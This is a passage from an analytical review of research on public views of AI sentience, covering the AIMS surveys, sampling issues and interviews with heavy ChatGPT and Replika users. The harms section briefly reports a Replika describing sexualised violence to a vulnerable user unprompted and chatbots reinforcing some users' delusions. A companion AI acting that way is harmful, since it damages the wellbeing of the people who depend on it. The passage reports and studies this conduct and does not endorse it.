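Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people, the largest sample) used all four descriptions. In Experiment 4, after setting aside the effect of autonomy, sentience accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in mind perception. Autonomy accounted for 11 per cent. Neither accounted for more than about 2 per cent of the variation in moral concern for AIs.

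The large effects are not surprising, because the mind perception scale includes having feelings, and half of the participants had just read that Corion has them. The same problem affects the paper's overall comparison, in which the average effect across all four experiments was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages include ratings of how sentient and how autonomous Corion seemed, which mainly show that participants had understood the description. Pauketat and colleagues report a consistent result without those two ratings, but they kept the mind perception scale in the comparison.

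The authors also conclude that sentience increases moral concern more than autonomy does, but the evidence is mixed. Autonomy had the larger effects in the first two experiments, which used different participants, while sentience had the larger effects in Experiment 3 and was only slightly ahead in Experiment 4. Experiment 4 showed more clearly that participants had the least concern after reading about a Corion with neither capacity. Adding either one raised concern, but adding both raised it no further.

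Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in every experiment that tested it, though in Experiment 4 it explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2. Sentience also increased support for bans in Experiment 2, but decreased it in Experiment 3 and did not change it in Experiment 4. The researchers suggest that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in the first three experiments, might explain some of the differences between experiments. They removed the labels for Experiment 4, but sentience still did not make people see AI as more harmful.

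Participants had read about only one AI, but the moral questions were about AIs in general. The changes in their answers are therefore also a kind of spillover, and they show that information about one AI can increase concern for others as well as reduce it. These experiments had no human version of Corion, so they cannot show whether people generalise this way more readily about AIs than about humans.

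## Surveys and interviews on sentient AI and chatbot relationships

Ezal and Corion were fictional, and participants knew them only from a few paragraphs. Manoli has also worked on two studies of the opinions people already hold about AI. One is the AIMS survey of the American public, and the other, which Manoli led, is about people who spend hours each week talking to a chatbot.

### The AIMS survey

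The newest AIMS results come from a survey of 1,099 US adults in November and December 2024. Of these, 17 per cent thought that sentient AIs already existed, 45 per cent thought they did not and 38 per cent were unsure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) also reports that 66 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat gives no results from it.

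Manoli is the fourth author of the peer-reviewed paper on the 2021 and 2023 results, which covers 3,500 people in three rounds, but is not an author of the institute's own reports on each round. Survey companies such as Ipsos recruit the participants from their panels. The researchers then weight the answers to match the US census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, so "nationally representative" means representative in those six respects. People who join survey panels may differ from other people in ways that this weighting cannot correct for.

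*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, which took place before the release of ChatGPT. A report of the same name (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the second, which had 1,169 participants and took place about five months after the release.

| Answer | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 71% |
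| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 45% |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% |
| Median forecast of when AI will be sentient | 10 years | 5 years |

None of these four changes was statistically significant, and only nine of the 93 comparisons between the two waves were. The significant changes included people feeling more threatened by AI, seeing more mind in existing systems (especially the ability to think analytically) and having more moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

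Pauketat summarizes the peer-reviewed paper less cautiously, writing that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 report supports this only for the companion robots, and several other measures of concern fell slightly. The paper includes a second round of data from 2023, which may explain the difference.

The 2021 and 2023 forecasts are hard to compare because the researchers swapped two answer codes between the surveys. In 2021, participants typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and -1 if they thought it already was. Someone who skimmed the instructions might type 0 to mean "zero years from now". In 2021 that answer would have counted as "never", which the researchers left out of the median. In 2023 it would have counted as "already" and pulled the median down. The swap could therefore explain some of the fall in the median from ten years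 to five.

### How wording and sampling change the answers

The main survey question about current AI is "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" It is easy to answer yes, because one sentient system anywhere in the world would be enough. The Sentience Institute reported that in 2023, 20 per cent of people thought that some AIs were already sentient, but only 10 per cent thought that ChatGPT was.

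The questions about respect and rights concern AIs assumed to be sentient, not today's chatbots. Support falls as the commitment becomes more concrete, with 71 per cent favouring respect for such AIs but only 38 per cent favouring legal rights. The percentages include people who "somewhat agree" and exclude those who chose "no opinion", which makes agreement look more widespread and firmer than it is.

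Support for a ban is harder to interpret. The institute's publications give two figures for 2023, 62 and 69 per cent, probably because they come from different rounds of the survey. The researchers also class support for a ban as "practical moral consideration", a category they define by actions and policies that might benefit sentient AIs. Some people may want a ban to prevent machines from suffering, but others may simply be afraid of the machines, so a high score on this measure can reflect hostility to AI as well as concern for it. Fear does seem to matter, since people in the first wave who were more cautious about AI development tended to show less concern for future sentient AIs.

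The results also depended on where the participants came from. In 2024 the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They used its "Representative Sample" option, yet the answers differed significantly from those of the main sample on 82 per cent of the questions. Only 11 per cent of the Prolific group thought sentient AIs already existed, 57 per cent supported a ban, and the group had less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 per cent of that gap, so researchers could not easily correct for it.

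The experiments on Corion used Prolific, as did part of the chatbot study below. Using Prolific is less of a problem for experiments, where random assignment makes the groups comparable, than for studies of how common an opinion is.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Replika is an app for creating an artificial companion. Users name the companion, design its appearance and choose its role, such as friend or romantic partner. ChatGPT is mainly sold as an assistant, but its users can become attached to it too. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

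Manoli and colleagues recruited 101 users of each chatbot through Prolific, Facebook, Reddit and Discord. All had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Users rated their chatbot in a survey on many qualities, including theory of mind, whose development in children Manoli had studied in Leipzig.

| Rating of the chatbot | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Significant difference |
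|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 2.14 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | Yes |
| Personhood | 2.30 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Theory of mind | 4.32 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Moral agency | 4.77 | 5.04 | No |
| Trust based on the relationship | 4.03 | 5.74 | Yes |
| Trust in performance | 4.49 | 4.56 | No |

Not all the rows are directly comparable. The sentience ratings are too spread out for a seven-point scale, so their scale must have been longer, and a 5.43 for sentience may be lower relative to its scale than a 5.04 for moral agency. The spread also shows that Replika users disagreed widely about whether their companion could feel.

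The two groups differed so much on sentience that the moral agency result suggests people can credit a chatbot with "a sense for what is right and wrong" without thinking that it feels anything. But this moral agency scale differs from the one in *The AI Double Standard* and does not separate positive from negative moral agency.

The researchers also asked about AI in general. 27.7 per cent of Replika users (28 people) thought some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT users (9 people). Just over half of each group expected AI to become sentient later, and the rest thought it never would. The results list nobody as unsure, whereas 38 per cent of the public were unsure in the 2024 AIMS survey, so these figures are not evidence that ChatGPT users are more sceptical than the average American.

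Replika users chose their chatbot, so these differences do not show that using it makes people see minds in machines. The users were more inclined to agree that artificial beings contain a spirit, and someone who already believes this is probably more likely to download an artificial companion. Replika users were also about seven years older on average, had less education and lower incomes, and reported more depression. The researchers ran further analyses that controlled for demographic characteristics, but these cannot show what people believed before they started using Replika.

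Manoli and colleagues emphasise that the two groups were otherwise surprisingly similar in personality and mental health, which is a little too strong. Replika users also reported more loneliness and anxiety, and the difference in loneliness was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A study with about 100 people in each group can easily miss differences of this size.

### Fluid use and bounded personhood

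Fifteen users of each chatbot then gave interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. The team analysed the interviews using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers build themes from the transcripts instead of sorting answers into preset categories. Manoli, the lead researcher, read the transcripts repeatedly, labelled passages that seemed meaningful and grouped the labels into themes. Manoli also used both chatbots several times a day for a month before the interviews, and kept a journal of personal assumptions that might affect the analysis.

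Pauketat conducted a tenth of the interviews and coded a tenth of the transcripts as a check. The researchers report "a high level of agreement" but give no figure. In this method the researcher's judgement is part of the analysis, so another team could reasonably find different themes in the same interviews.

One theme is fluid use, or moving between companionship and practical help with the same chatbot. A 37-year-old man began asking ChatGPT for medical advice after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition. In time he also confided in it and looked to it for emotional support. About a third of the ChatGPT users had similarly come to use it for companionship, and about half of the Replika users had started asking their companion for practical help, for instance with writing.

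These shares come from 30 volunteers and are weak evidence about users in general. Manoli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 10 per cent of Replika users used it for practical purposes. In their own survey, most people gave their chatbot the role its maker advertises. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, and Replika users ranked "friend" highest. The researchers suggest that people's ideas of what a chatbot is for may lag behind how they use it. The question format may also matter, because ranking 16 roles shows which role comes first but not how many a person uses.

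Bounded personhood is the pattern of feeling close to a chatbot without regarding it as a real person. One 52-year-old man turned to Replika when he was lonely after separating from his wife. Two years later he described himself as "married" to his companion and was expecting a virtual child with her. He felt more comfortable talking to her than to "most breathing people". Yet he was "not ready" to believe she really had thoughts and emotions, and he said humans should come first "at all times".

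Manoli and colleagues attribute this reluctance to a belief that humans are unique, shame about using a chatbot, and the wish to keep control of a companion that one can switch off. These explanations are interpretations of the interviews, and the study did not test them against one another. The pattern is also less general than the paper sometimes implies. The researchers find the tension in the "vast majority" of Replika users, but also report that about half of them attributed genuine humanlike qualities to their companion.

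The pattern is not necessarily a contradiction, since people cry over characters in novels without believing they exist. But many of the users described a conflict between feeling that the chatbot was real during a conversation and thinking, on reflection, that this was impossible.

### Benefits, harms and design advice

All 15 Replika users said the chatbot had helped their mental health. A woman with a visible disability, who had largely stopped going out, wrote a plan with her Replika for leaving the house and could text it if she needed help. More than half of the ChatGPT users described practical benefits, such as working faster. One manager asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit he did not know.

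About a third of the users of both chatbots also reported harm. Some were ashamed of the relationship and hid it from family and friends. One woman began using ChatGPT for her studies, came to rely on it for everything and felt she could no longer think for herself. Three Replika users had disturbing experiences during role play. The woman who had made the plan for going out had nightmares for several days after her Replika unexpectedly described sexualised violence. Another user had seen people in online groups whose delusions the chatbot had reinforced.

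The researchers conclude that most people used chatbots in a healthy way, and that chatbots supplemented human relationships without replacing them. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from current heavy users' accounts of themselves, and people who had quit because a chatbot harmed them could not take part. Nobody measured the users' loneliness or confidence before they started using chatbots. The interviews also include a clear counterexample, a 43-year-old man who stopped looking for human partners as soon as he met his Replika.

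Their design advice has several parts:

- Chatbots should acknowledge users' feelings without presenting themselves as fully sentient.
- They should encourage users to take breaks and see other people.
- Companies should filter harmful content, explain what data they collect and give vulnerable users extra protection.
- The introduction to an app could present emotional use as common and healthy, to reduce shame.

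The study did not test any of this advice. The first three suggestions would be sensible even if the researchers were wrong about the benefits, but the last depends on their being right. A company that told new users that emotional reliance on its app is healthy would be making a claim this study cannot support, and it would profit if users believed it.

### Whether views of one chatbot spread to all AI

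Manoli and colleagues also looked for moral spillover from a person's own chatbot to AI in general. They correlated users' opinions of their chatbot with their opinions of AI in general, after adjusting for AI literacy, general attitudes to AI and the tendency to see machines as humanlike or as having a spirit. The strongest correlation was between support for the chatbot's rights and support for AI rights, at 0.78 for ChatGPT users and 0.72 for Replika users.

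These numbers don't show whether people come to care about one chatbot and then about others, or already favour rights for AIs and apply this view to the chatbot. The authors accept that their results are correlational and may partly reflect attitudes users already had. Elsewhere they are less careful and imply causation, writing that "personal chatbot interactions shape societal AI beliefs".

The correlations are also high partly because the questions are nearly identical. One item is that no one should be able to "turn off or kill" the user's own chatbot, and its counterpart is the same statement about AIs. Anyone who agrees with the statement about AIs should agree with the one about the chatbot, because the chatbot is an AI. This would produce a strong correlation even if using a chatbot had never changed anyone's mind.

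Some other results fit spillover better. Replika users, who were more attached to their chatbot, showed many more links between their views of it and their views of AI in general. But their views of their Replika's morality had no significant link with any of their general views. The AI double standard experiments are better evidence of spillover because the researchers randomly assigned the stories participants read, though reading about an office saboteur is very different from talking to a companion chatbot for two years.

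Manoli and colleagues propose a similar experiment with real chatbots, in which researchers would assign people to different kinds of conversation and then measure their trust in AI.

### Later research on AI companions

In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) report an experiment close to this proposal, although they varied what people read about the chatbot and not the conversation itself. They recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum. Some participants read that a Replika called Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and others read that Jackie was a program with neither. Each participant then talked to Jackie for 15 minutes and rated how suitable Jackie would be as a companion.

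Most were sceptical. The description of a mind made them somewhat more open to feeling in tune with Jackie, but no more likely to think that Jackie could inspire or improve them. People who already believed before the conversation that AI could feel were more open to feeling in tune with Jackie, and people who already believed it could plan and judge were more open to being inspired or improved by Jackie.

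This suggests that some of the differences between Replika and ChatGPT users may have existed before they chose a chatbot, since people who see more mind in AI seem readier to accept it as a companion. Using a chatbot could also change how much mind people see in AI. The result doesn't contradict bounded personhood, because a 15-minute first conversation can't show what people believe after months of attachment.

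In the literature review of *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) refer to "digital companionship" as part of a new and fast-growing field. They studied newspaper articles, social media posts and interviews with 57 AI professionals. One of the main debates they found was over whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind", and many of the chatbot users shared this uncertainty. The reference is not independent support for the companionship study's findings, because the 2026 paper's data do not test them and Anthis is an author of both papers.
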